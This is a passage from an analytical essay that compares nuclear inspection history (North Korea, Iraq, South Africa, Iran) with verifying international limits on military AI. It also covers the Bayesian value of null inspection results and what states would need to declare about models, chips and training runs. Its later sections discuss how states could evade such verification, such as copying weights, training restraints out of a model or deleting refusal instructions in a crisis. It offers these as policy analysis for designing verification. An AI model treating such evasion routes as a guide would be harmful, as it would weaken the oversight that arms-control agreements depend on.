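These inspectors had the formal right to go anywhere in a defeated country, and other governments gave them intelligence. Even so, Iraq made its main admissions only when the inspectors already had proof. Ordinary safeguards inspectors in the 1980s had neither that access nor that intelligence.

### North Korea's ninety grams

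North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. In its initial report of 4 May that year, it declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Officials said it came from a few damaged fuel rods removed from the small reactor at Yongbyon and reprocessed in a single campaign in spring 1990. In a reprocessing campaign, a plant dissolves a batch of spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium from the uranium and the radioactive waste. The work took place next to the reactor complex, in a half-equipped plant that the government called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

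Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. By July 1992 the results no longer fitted the declaration. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes how the agency's analysts used americium-241 to estimate when North Korea had separated the plutonium. The method works as follows:

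1. Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes. One of them, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241, which is a different element.
2. Reprocessing removes the americium along with the waste, so newly purified plutonium contains almost none.
3. From then on, americium builds up again as the plutonium-241 decays. Americium-241 has a half-life of about 432 years, so hardly any of it disappears over a few years.
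4. The laboratory measures R, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, and calculates the age in years:

*age = (14.3 ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + R)*

In mid-1992, plutonium purified one year earlier would have contained about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241. Plutonium purified two years earlier would have contained about 10, and three years earlier about 16. If North Korea had purified all the sampled plutonium in 1990, as it claimed, every sample should have given a figure near 10. Instead, the analyses suggested separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

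The ratio does not depend on the size of the sample, so a speck of dust is enough. But a mixture can give a misleading date. A sample with equal parts of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 would average about 10 atoms per 100, the same as plutonium from 1990, which is one reason to measure particles individually. The IAEA Bulletin describes doing this with an electron microscope, on particles a thousandth of a millimetre across. The method dates only the last purification and does not show how much plutonium went through the plant.

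The plutonium isotopes in the product and the waste did not match either. Reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements but does not change the proportions of its isotopes, so plutonium in the product and waste from one batch of fuel should have the same share of plutonium-240. The mismatch implied that North Korea had processed other fuel as well. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, and so had contained more plutonium.

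North Korean officials replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had not properly allowed for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought a few of the discrepancies could have innocent explanations, but the measurements from the glove boxes were much harder to explain that way.

Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium North Korea was hiding. It was a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from an older research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union, but it could have been several kilograms if the fuel came from the Yongbyon reactor. To find out, the inspectors needed to see the rest of the waste.

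### Two waste sites and a refusal

American satellite photographs suggested two sites where that waste might be. Early pictures of one site at Yongbyon showed a concrete structure with a pattern of round and square holes, typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors. In later pictures, earth and landscaping covered it, and a new, barely used store stood nearby for inspectors to see. The other site was a building about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Earth piled around the lower of its two storeys had turned that floor into a basement. Trenches between the two buildings suggested buried pipes.

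Inspectors had visited this building on 14 September 1992 and seen only a single storey, which was under military control. According to Albright, they had not yet received the photographs and had no equipment that could detect a basement. When the agency asked to return and take samples, North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the request relied on information from a third party.

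The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that a site's military character did not exempt it from inspection, and that the agency's own samples had already cast doubt on the completeness of North Korea's declaration. Because of those samples, the agency could argue that the declaration contradicted itself and that the photographs merely showed where to look. Without the samples, it would have been asking to enter an army building on the word of North Korea's main enemy.

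On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested access to the two sites under the agreement's provision for special inspections. The Board supported the request on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, eleven months after the initial report, the Board found the country in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still refused to open the sites.

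The reactor's fuel was a second record of its past. North Korea claimed that nearly all of it was the original load from 1986. If that was false, rods from known positions in the core would have shown too little irradiation for their supposed age. The agency asked to set aside a few hundred such rods when North Korea emptied the reactor in spring 1994. Instead, operators unloaded the core far faster than they had told the agency to expect and offered samples from the cooling pond. By then, inspectors could no longer tell which position a rod had come from.

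The amount of hidden plutonium could therefore only be estimated. Albright thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005* gives about 10 kilograms as a reasonable upper limit. Inspectors had good evidence that North Korea's declaration was false, but the declared amount could have been wrong by a factor of two or a hundred.

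### The enrichment plant of 2010

North Korea also pursued enriched uranium, which the evidence from plutonium did not help uncover. For years the government denied having an enrichment programme. It first admitted to one in June 2009, two months after expelling the IAEA's inspectors.

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials showed a new plant at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a modern, small industrial-scale facility with 2,000 centrifuges, on the site where the country made its reactor fuel. In a later article for the American Physical Society, Hecker recalled that he had long believed a programme existed but was stunned by the sight of the plant. He had expected to see a couple of dozen centrifuges, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea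 Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010).

Outsiders had been right that North Korea was enriching uranium, but at least one of the best-informed had badly underestimated the scale. They learned the truth because the government decided to show them the plant. After the visit, they still did not know whether the plant was running or whether it was the only one. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* reports that US officials thought North Korea probably had other secret enrichment plants.

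### When declared items give hidden ones away

Inspecting declared items can reveal undeclared ones if the hidden activity used some of the same material or equipment and left a measurable trace there that the state can neither remove nor explain.

North Korea's plutonium met this condition because the undeclared campaigns had used the same glove boxes as the declared one. Checking whether the declaration was correct therefore also revealed that it was incomplete. To avoid detection, officials would have needed a false history consistent with the americium, the isotopes in the waste and the irradiation of the fuel. They would also have had to guess how precisely foreign laboratories could measure all three.

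Iraq's main programme did not meet the condition, because it used undeclared uranium in undeclared buildings. The development of Iraq's early separators left some traces at Tuwaitha, but inspectors in the 1980s did not take dust samples and had no access to the buildings where the work was done. The environmental sampling that the IAEA introduced afterwards might have detected that work, but it would not have led inspectors to Tarmiya, which they had no reason to visit.

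In North Korea, the samples revealed a discrepancy in the declared material, which gave inspectors grounds to demand an explanation, and the photographs showed them where to look. Inspectors in Iraq had neither kind of evidence before the war.

Copying an AI model's weights is closer to the Iraqi case, because it leaves no trace in the declared file. Training or running a hidden model on declared chips is more like the North Korean case, because it uses processing time and electricity that the state has to account for. However, computer records may be easier to falsify than the isotopes in a glove box.

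### The record of nuclear verification

Baker reviews IAEA safeguards, arms control between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests. In each area, the strongest widely adopted system has no known major failure. For safeguards, that system is comprehensive agreements with an Additional Protocol, and for arms control it is the inspections and data exchanges under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and its successors for long-range weapons. The only serious allegation of secret cheating under those treaties came from the United States, which accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in that case. The sensor network for the test ban detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

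Most of the failures occurred under safeguards agreements without the Additional Protocol. Under those agreements, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and related purchases by South Korea. Yet Baker finds no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. The audit of declared material seems to have worked well enough that governments seeking a bomb bypassed it.

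All the programmes that inspectors missed came to light or ended before they produced a weapon, though the inspectors deserve little of the credit. A war exposed Iraq's programme, and Libya gave up its own in secret talks with the United States and Britain. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, years before the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. In North Korea, inspectors spotted the problem almost at once, which gave other governments time to act, but those governments failed to stop the programme. North Korea is the only violator of the treaty to have acquired nuclear weapons, as Carlson notes in the Belfer Center paper.

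The clean record of the stronger systems is encouraging, but it rests on very few tests. A system that misses 60% of serious violations would still have a 6% chance of catching three out of three. Baker acknowledges that the Protocol is nearly untested against secret weapons work, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying it.

The record also leaves out any violations nobody has discovered. Baker thinks there are probably few, partly because a bomb brings deterrence and prestige only if others know about it, so governments have a reason to reveal a successful programme. This argument would be weaker for military AI, because a state that had promised to restrain its models might gain most from an unconstrained one by keeping it secret until a war.

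## When finding nothing is evidence that nothing is there

IAEA inspectors found no sign of a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in the 1980s, when thousands of people were working on one, or in early 2003, when there was none. The 2003 finding was much stronger evidence that no programme existed, because by then inspectors could go anywhere in the country. In the 1980s they had been seeing only about a quarter of one research centre, twice a year.

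### What a null result is worth

A search that finds no violation produces a null result. The value of that result depends on *p*, the probability before the search that a hidden programme exists, and *d*, the probability that the search would find the programme if it existed.

Imagine a hundred states, of which twenty have a hidden programme, so that *p* is 20%. Inspectors search all hundred with a *d* of 80%. They catch sixteen of the cheats and miss four. They also find nothing in the eighty honest states, which makes eighty-four null results, four of them wrong. A state that has passed this search therefore has a 4.8% chance of hiding a programme. If *d* is only 30%, the inspectors miss fourteen cheats, and 14 of the 94 null results are wrong, or 14.9%. The general formula is:

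*probability after a null result = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]*

| Probability before the search | After, if *d* = 30% | After, if *d* = 80% | After, if *d* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 16.7% | 4.8% |

The formula assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state. False alarms would change the result only slightly here. If one honest state in ten set off an alarm, the 4.8% would become 5.3%. A *d* of zero matters far more, because the search then leaves the probability unchanged.

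Governments usually accept that inspectors found nothing, but argue about *d*, the chance that the search would have found something if it were there. They may also disagree about *p*, but a good enough search brings their estimates closer together. In the table, a government that starts at 50% and one that starts at 5% both end up below 5% if they accept that *d* is 95%. If one of them thinks the search had almost no chance of finding anything, repeating it will not help, because the same objection applies each time.

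Inspectors can't tell *d* from the result of a search, because a search that misses something looks exactly like one with nothing to find. They can estimate it from the physical traces a programme must leave, or from exercises in which colleagues hide things for them to find. They can also look at past performance, but the nuclear record that Baker compiled contains too few known attempts to cheat under the stronger systems to settle the value of *d*. It also depends on what is hidden. The same team in the same country might be almost certain to find an enrichment plant but very unlikely to find a crate.

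### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

In April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, as well as its nuclear programme. Iraq had to declare these weapons and missiles and have them destroyed under international supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear side, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

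Iraqi officials declared part of the arsenal. In the summer of 1991 they secretly destroyed most of the rest, with no inspectors present and without adequate records, which left Iraq with far fewer weapons but no good way to show it. In March 1992 they admitted that they had destroyed missiles and chemical weapons this way, but they still denied that Iraq had ever had a biological weapons programme.

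UNSCOM tried to reconstruct what had happened. Missiles leave metal wreckage with serial numbers, which inspectors could dig up and compare with Soviet delivery records. They eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. They could not count bacteria that had been killed with chemicals and poured on the ground, so they looked at what had gone into the programme. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq could not explain what had become of some 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995, faced with this evidence, it admitted to having produced biological agents but denied having put them into weapons.

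Five weeks later, on 8 August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government was afraid of what he would reveal and hurried to disclose it before he could. It admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and to a crash programme in 1990 to make a nuclear bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. It also led inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm, where they found boxes holding more than half a million pages of documents. Officials claimed that Kamel had hidden them there on his own initiative.

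Kamel told UN inspectors in Amman that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's weapons and that none remained. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, and Saddam's men killed him within days. The notes of the interview stayed confidential until early 2003.

The defection raised estimates of *p* because it showed that Iraq had lied for four years about a whole class of weapons, and it lowered estimates of *d* because inspectors had spent those years in the country without learning about the filled warheads. Before August 1995, an observer who put *p* at 20% and *d* at 80% would have had a 5% suspicion after a null result. If the defection moved those estimates to 50% and 30%, the same result would have left a 41% suspicion.

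The rise in *p* was reasonable, but the fall in *d* was less so, because most of what came out in August 1995 concerned past activity. Iraq had destroyed the warheads in 1991, so no inspector could have found them in a bunker in 1994. Before Kamel left the country, UNSCOM had also worked out from the growth medium that Iraq had run a biological programme. The episode did show that Iraqi officials could keep a secret about the past, and that inspectors should not rely on their word.

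### Unaccounted for

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors resume work for almost four years. UNSCOM left a list of items that Iraq had not accounted for. Hans Blix, who had headed the IAEA in the 1990s and now ran UNSCOM's successor, described the main ones to the Security Council on 27 January 2003.

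One entry came from an Iraqi air force document showing that Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared using 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held around 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Another entry was for anthrax. Iraq had declared making 8,500 litres, which would fit in one road tanker. It said it had destroyed all of it in 1991, but offered no convincing evidence for either claim.

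An item is unaccounted for when the records do not show what became of it. It may be in a bunker, or soldiers may have fired it in 1986 and recorded it badly. Blix told the Council on 14 February that one "must not jump to the conclusion" that such items existed, although he could not rule out that they did. President George W. Bush had gone much further in his State of the Union address in January, listing quantities of anthrax, botulinum toxin and nerve agent and telling Congress that Saddam had given no evidence of having destroyed them.

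Missing records are evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that a state with hidden weapons is more likely to lack records than a state without them. A government hiding weapons has no destruction records to show, but neither does one that blew up its weapons hastily and in secret, as Iraq had admitted doing. The gaps in Iraq's paperwork therefore did little to distinguish the two cases, yet many officials treated them as close to proof that Iraq had hidden weapons.

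Iraq's behaviour added to the suspicion. Its officials had obstructed inspectors throughout the 1990s and kept them out of presidential palaces, which made them look as if they were hiding something. They were hiding several things, including documents and Saddam Hussein's whereabouts.

### The inspections of 2002–03 and their test

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002. In a speech that August, Vice-President Dick Cheney had argued that their return would provide no assurance of Iraq's compliance, and he mentioned how much the outside world had learned from defectors. In terms of the formula, he put *d* at or near zero, and if he was right, no number of null results could have mattered.

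Over the next sixteen weeks Blix's teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying the missiles under their supervision. Blix said later that tips from intelligence agencies had led to finds in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. The lack of weapons finds from these tips should have carried weight at the time, because either the agencies knew where the weapons were, and searches based on their tips had a high *d*, or they did not know, and the case for a high *p* was weaker than it seemed.

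The nuclear null result was the strongest. A bomb programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large plant and a trained workforce. The IAEA already knew from the 1990s who the Iraqi specialists were and what they had built. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. Sixteen weeks of visits justified much less confidence that Iraq was not hiding a tanker's worth of anthrax. Public debate about "weapons of mass destruction" tended to treat the nuclear and biological cases as one.

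The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led organisation of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country. It had captured files and could question former officials in custody. Its first head, David Kay, had led inspectors in Iraq in 1991. Its main report, published in October 2004 under his successor Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

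The group also found reasons why Iraq had behaved suspiciously. Saddam hoped to revive some programmes once sanctions ended, and meanwhile wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous. Some of his subordinates kept secrets from him. According to the group, scientists who had dumped anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991 were still too frightened to say so in 2003.

We can't judge from hindsight alone how confident anyone should have been in early 2003, because even a poor search gives the right answer when there is nothing to find. But the nuclear inspectors could explain why their *d* was high, and their critics mostly answered by citing a deception from before 1995. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, writes in his Belfer Center paper that the lesson for governments is to take care to get their conclusions right before they turn to enforcement.

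### Checking South Africa's past

South Africa also asked inspectors to believe that it had given up an arsenal without them present. It had dismantled its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and did not at first tell the IAEA that they had existed. President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had built six bombs and part of a seventh. His government had shredded the designs but kept the uranium and the operating records of the plant that enriched it.

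The uranium for the bombs had come from one pilot plant near Pretoria, which closed in 1990. The inspectors wanted to know how much highly enriched uranium it could have made in its lifetime, so that they could compare the total with the declared stock. They worked through the plant's daily logs, including those for a long stoppage after a chemical accident in 1979, and then checked the logs against the uranium itself with an isotope balance.

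An isotope balance works because enrichment moves uranium-235 around but does not create or destroy it. Suppose a plant has taken in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 710 kilograms of uranium-235. The state declares 300 kilograms of product at 90% enrichment, which accounts for 270 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 440 kilograms should still be in the 99.7 tonnes of depleted uranium the plant left behind, which should therefore average 0.44% uranium-235. If the state had secretly made and kept an extra significant quantity, the average would be about 0.42%.

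To detect this, inspectors have to measure the average enrichment of a hundred tonnes of waste to within about 0.02 percentage points. The waste sits in many cylinders filled over many years at varying enrichments, and the original measurements may have been rough because nobody cared much about it. In South Africa, the first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. More work on the depleted uranium and the operating history narrowed it, and in 1993 the agency judged the balance consistent with the declared production.

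An isotope balance for one plant gives no information about a second plant, so the inspectors depended on access to sites and people. The government invited them to go anywhere at any time, within reason, and to talk to people who had worked on the programme. They visited the former weapons buildings, checked the record of uranium returned from each bomb, and watched workers disable the test shafts in the Kalahari desert.

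The IAEA reported finding no evidence that the initial inventory was incomplete, but warned that completeness is inherently difficult to verify in a country with a long and substantial nuclear history. Measurement error could have hidden a small quantity of material. That error was bounded, because the amount of natural uranium fed into the plant limited how much could have come out.

South Africa's openness helped, and so did its change of government policy, which gave outsiders a reason to put *p* lower than they did for Iraq. But goodwill does not explain the whole difference between the two cases. Even a fully cooperative Iraq could not have given inspectors 8,500 litres of anthrax to measure after its scientists had poured it away.

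### Iran and the loss of continuity of knowledge

Seals, cameras and regular checks give inspectors an unbroken record of nuclear material, so they can keep relying on an earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this record "continuity of knowledge".

The evidence from finding nothing can weaken gradually. Years before the attacks of 2025, Rafael Grossi warned the IAEA's Board that Iran was not letting inspectors reach their monitoring equipment. In the statement, which Crisis Group quotes, he said that confidence in the agency's continuity of knowledge was declining over time and had recently fallen further.

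Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff. Two weeks before the bombing began, the agency had completed a long review of Iran's past nuclear activities. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* says the review found clear evidence that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, but no evidence of a current illicit weapons programme. The null result on a current weapons programme covers only the period up to May 2025.

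The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, gives the last known figures. On the day the 2025 bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and calculated the rest from operating records. A year later, the agency could not provide any information on the stockpile's size, composition or location. It judged that 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities had escaped the attacks, but during the reporting period its inspectors had entered only the Bushehr power station.

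The material is small enough to move easily. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, estimates that the uranium enriched to 60% would fit in sixteen or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. Sixteen cylinders have a combined volume of less than a fifth of a cubic metre. The IAEA has seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran stored some of the uranium, but cannot tell from the images what the vehicles carried.

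Iran also has a declared enrichment plant that the inspectors cannot find. Iran told the agency about the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told member states in November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

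The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (ABC News, 2026) explains that the vote concerned an older question of completeness, the uranium traces at undeclared sites. Little had changed by 19 November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran had argued in February that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable.

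The agency says it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted uranium. This reflects a lack of evidence and is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. The agency has not searched the bombed sites since June 2025, so it has no null result for them from that period.

Earlier null results also lose value once inspections stop. Suppose the probability that a country has a hidden programme is 4.8% when inspectors leave, and that a government without one has a 3% chance of starting one in any year. After eighteen months without inspections, the probability has risen to about 9%.

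How much the agency could recover depends on what it has lost track of. Inspectors can measure uranium again, and if they found all the tagged cylinders intact, with the right contents, they could close most of the gap in their knowledge in a few weeks. If they found only 400 kilograms, the missing 41 kilograms would contain about one significant quantity of uranium-235, and they would have to decide whether bombs had scattered it or somebody had taken it away. Rauf, who once headed verification policy at the IAEA, expects that the debris, damaged records and dispersed material could leave lasting doubts about whether anything Iran declares is correct and complete. Centrifuges would be harder to account for because the agency has had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021 and therefore has no baseline against which to compare a new count.

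Continuity of knowledge would be more fragile for AI models than for uranium. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders in a uranium store after a camera fails for an hour, but if monitoring of a server fails for that long, no later check can rule out that someone copied the model's weights.

### Whether anyone can prove a negative

If a search has any chance of finding a hidden programme and never raises false alarms, finding nothing makes it less likely that the programme exists. US Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld used the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" when answering a question about terrorism and weapons of mass destruction at NATO headquarters in June 2002. The saying holds only when *d* is zero, as it nearly was for Iraq's enrichment plants in the 1980s.

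A related claim, that nobody can prove a negative, is true in a narrow sense. Unless *d* is exactly 100%, the formula never gives zero, and no inspectorate can search everywhere in a country. In a declaration of November 1945, which Carlson and colleagues quote, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada acknowledged that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against a nation "bent on aggression" producing atomic weapons.

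People often establish negatives with high confidence, though, when they can limit what they are looking for. A customs officer can be nearly sure that a van contains no elephant but much less sure that it contains no diamond. Likewise, the agency's null result is worth most when it is looking within a defined place and period for something that is above a certain size and must leave known traces. The South African inspectors had to show only that one plant had not made enough undeclared enriched uranium for a bomb, not that there was no stray enriched uranium in the country.

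Iraq also shows the difference between a bounded claim and an absolute one. Between 2004 and 2011, American troops came across roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions there, most of them corroded leftovers from before 1991. It would therefore have been wrong to say in 2003 that Iraq contained no chemical shells, but right to say that it had no usable stockpile, which was the claim that mattered for the decision to go to war.

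The claim that no other copy of a hidden AI model's file exists resembles the claim about stray shells, and no search of a country for a copy would have a *d* much above zero. The claim that nobody is running a thousand copies outside the declared sites is bounded, because running that many would take about 16,000 chips and a building and power supply large enough for them. A search for these that finds nothing can therefore be evidence that nobody is running the copies.

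### Who has to prove it

The Security Council put the burden of proof on Iraq. Inspectors were there to verify what Iraq showed them, and Blix often reminded Iraqi officials that producing the evidence was their job. Such a rule makes sense because the inspected state knows what it did and controls the files, the sites and the witnesses. If inspectors had to prove a violation before anyone could act, a state could protect itself by obstructing them.

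The rule doesn't work when an honest state cannot meet it, because honest and dishonest states then both fail and inspectors cannot use the result to tell them apart. Iraq was close to this position by 2003, through its own fault.

Refusing access is more informative than lacking records, but it is not proof either. If 60% of states with a hidden programme would refuse a particular inspection, and 20% of states without one would too, a refusal raises the probability for a state with a *p* of 20% to 43%. That is a serious reason to press for entry, although the state is still more likely than not to have no hidden programme. Carlson concedes that some governments with nothing to hide may refuse because they think the IAEA is under Western influence. A government whose nuclear sites have just been bombed also has a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret.

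An agreement can make the burden fairer by specifying from the start which records states must keep and by requiring them to destroy prohibited items only in front of inspectors. A missing record would then be harder to excuse than Iraq's were, because an honest state would have had the duty and the opportunity to keep it. The gap would still be a reason for inspectors to search a specific place or question a specific witness before any government concluded that the state was hiding a weapon.

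## What a state would have to declare

Nobody can call a declaration complete until the parties have agreed on what belongs in it. Nuclear negotiators could start from kilograms of uranium and plutonium, but AI has no such obvious unit. Panda and McKeon warn people who work on AI verification that definitions are "really annoying (and critical)".

In the example, state A declared forty systems at twelve sites. The parties could instead have agreed to list models, copies, training runs, chips or data centres. Their choice determines what counts as an omission and whether inspectors have any chance of finding one.

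### What the entries could be

A list of models seems the natural choice, because the agreed restraint is a property of a model. The state could identify each model by its hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so inspectors can confirm that the file on a server is the one in the declaration. A product name is much less precise. The French company Mistral previewed its Large 4 model in October 2026, trained it for three more weeks and then published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Both versions have the same name, but the preview scored 28% on a coding test and the published version scored 41%.

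A complete list of models, taken literally, would include every model in the country. No government could compile one, because universities, companies and hobbyists make new versions every day by fine-tuning old ones. The parties would have to narrow the list, perhaps to models above a certain size or models the armed forces use.

A list of copies would cover state A's disk directly, but it would be out of date within minutes, because data centres load and unload models as demand changes and backup software copies files automatically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that many kinds of agreement depend on monitoring every copy of a deployed model, which is difficult because inspectors would have to know about all inference. It suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely. *Verifying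 International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can decrypt them. These measures could work if developers protected the model from the start, but they would come too late if someone had already copied it.

Training runs are easier to count, because the large ones occupy thousands of chips for weeks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty that would require states to get approval for any run above 10^22 operations and would ban runs above 10^24. At 40% of their top speed, sixteen H100s would reach the lower limit in 18 days, and a thousand would reach the higher one in 29 days. A complete list would include every run above the lower limit since an agreed date. It would not include the model on the disk if A had trained that model before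 the agreed date.

Chips and data centres are physical objects, and a complete list would give the location of every chip above a certain performance. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on such a list. Organisations would declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. The declaration would be complete if the country had no other large clusters and made no other large-scale use of the declared ones. A cluster is large if it has thousands of high-end chips, and a use is large-scale if it keeps that many busy for months. Chips in many buildings count as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. The parties would still have to decide which chips to include and revise that decision over time, because a chip that only data centres buy today may be in home computers a few years from now.

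The location of a data centre reveals less than the contents of its servers, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Even so, *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that armed forces will resist telling a rival where all their chips are. It discusses specialised hardware that would let inspectors monitor chips without learning their exact locations.

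A deployed system is a model together with its instructions, its software and any equipment it can control. A complete list would include every system in the armed forces that could help to start an attack. Negotiators would argue about where to draw the line, since a model that schedules fuel deliveries could also schedule bombers. The list would also reveal part of each state's war plans to a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that even after five years of serious effort, inspectors could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent.

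The most workable declaration would combine several of these lists. Inspectors would try to establish that the list of chips is complete, because chips are countable. The state would also declare the models and systems running on each cluster, with their hashes, and inspectors would check that those entries are correct. To use any other model, the state would then need hidden chips or would have to lie about what its declared chips were doing.

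### Hard cases

A state can leave a constrained model undeclared or declare an unconstrained one, so negotiators would have to decide how to treat several borderline cases.

An exact copy of a declared model refuses the same orders as the original. If the declaration identifies models by hash, the existing entry arguably covers the copy. States need backups, so an agreement that banned them would put every state in breach. A copy that runs on undeclared chips is more worrying, even if it still has its restraints, because inspectors cannot check that it keeps them. A sensible rule would allow stored copies at declared sites and count any copy running elsewhere as an undeclared parallel system.

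The clearest violation is a copy of the declared model with its restraints trained out. The altered file has a different hash, so a state could not pass it off as the declared model if inspectors could check the hash of the file the chips had loaded.

Checkpoints are a problem even for honest states. Developers save these snapshots of the weights during training so they can resume after a failure, and a state might have hundreds from before its developers added the restraints. Some would have little military use because they can't follow instructions well, since developers often teach a model to do that at the same stage as they teach it to refuse. The parties could require states to declare old checkpoints and delete them in front of inspectors, which would avoid Iraq's mistake of destroying weapons without witnesses. But inspectors couldn't tell from watching a deletion whether the state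 had already made copies.

Open-weight models, such as Mistral Large 4, are models whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in tests of cyber misuse, but nobody trained it to meet the terms of an agreement between A and B. If possession alone were a violation, a single student's download would put a state in breach, so the agreement would have to restrict what the armed forces do with these models. Because both sides can download them, a hidden model gives its owner an advantage only to the extent that it is better than the best public one. That margin can be substantial. Human graders comparing answers to coding questions preferred Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, to Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases.

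A stolen model would not appear in the thief's records of training runs, because the training took place in another country. The victim may not notice the theft, since the original is still there. A state that declared the model would be confessing to espionage, so it would have a reason to omit the model even if it had no plans to use it in a war.

If A's armed forces rent chips in a third country, a list of the chips on A's territory can be complete and still omit the system. The parties could require each state to declare the computing it controls abroad as well as the chips it hosts. Inspectors could then compare the customer's declaration with the cloud company's, much as nuclear inspectors compare the shipping plant's records with the receiving plant's. This depends on the third country taking part. Baker and colleagues think every state that hosts large-scale AI compute would need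 to make commitments, because any of them could rent it to a party to the agreement.

Finally, a declared model may behave differently when its instructions change. Operators usually put standing instructions before each request to a model. If one of these is to refuse orders to attack, an operator can delete it in a crisis without changing the weights or their hash. The list of models would still be correct and complete, but the system in use would no longer be the one inspectors tested. Inspectors can reduce this risk by testing the model with many sets of instructions, including instructions to attack. The parties should count a restraint only if the model still shows it in these tests.

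These cases suggest defining an undeclared parallel system by who controls it and what it is for. It is any AI system that a state's armed forces run, or keep for use, and that the declaration does not list, regardless of who trained the model or where the chips are, which includes the disk but not the student's download.

### Weights compared with fissile material
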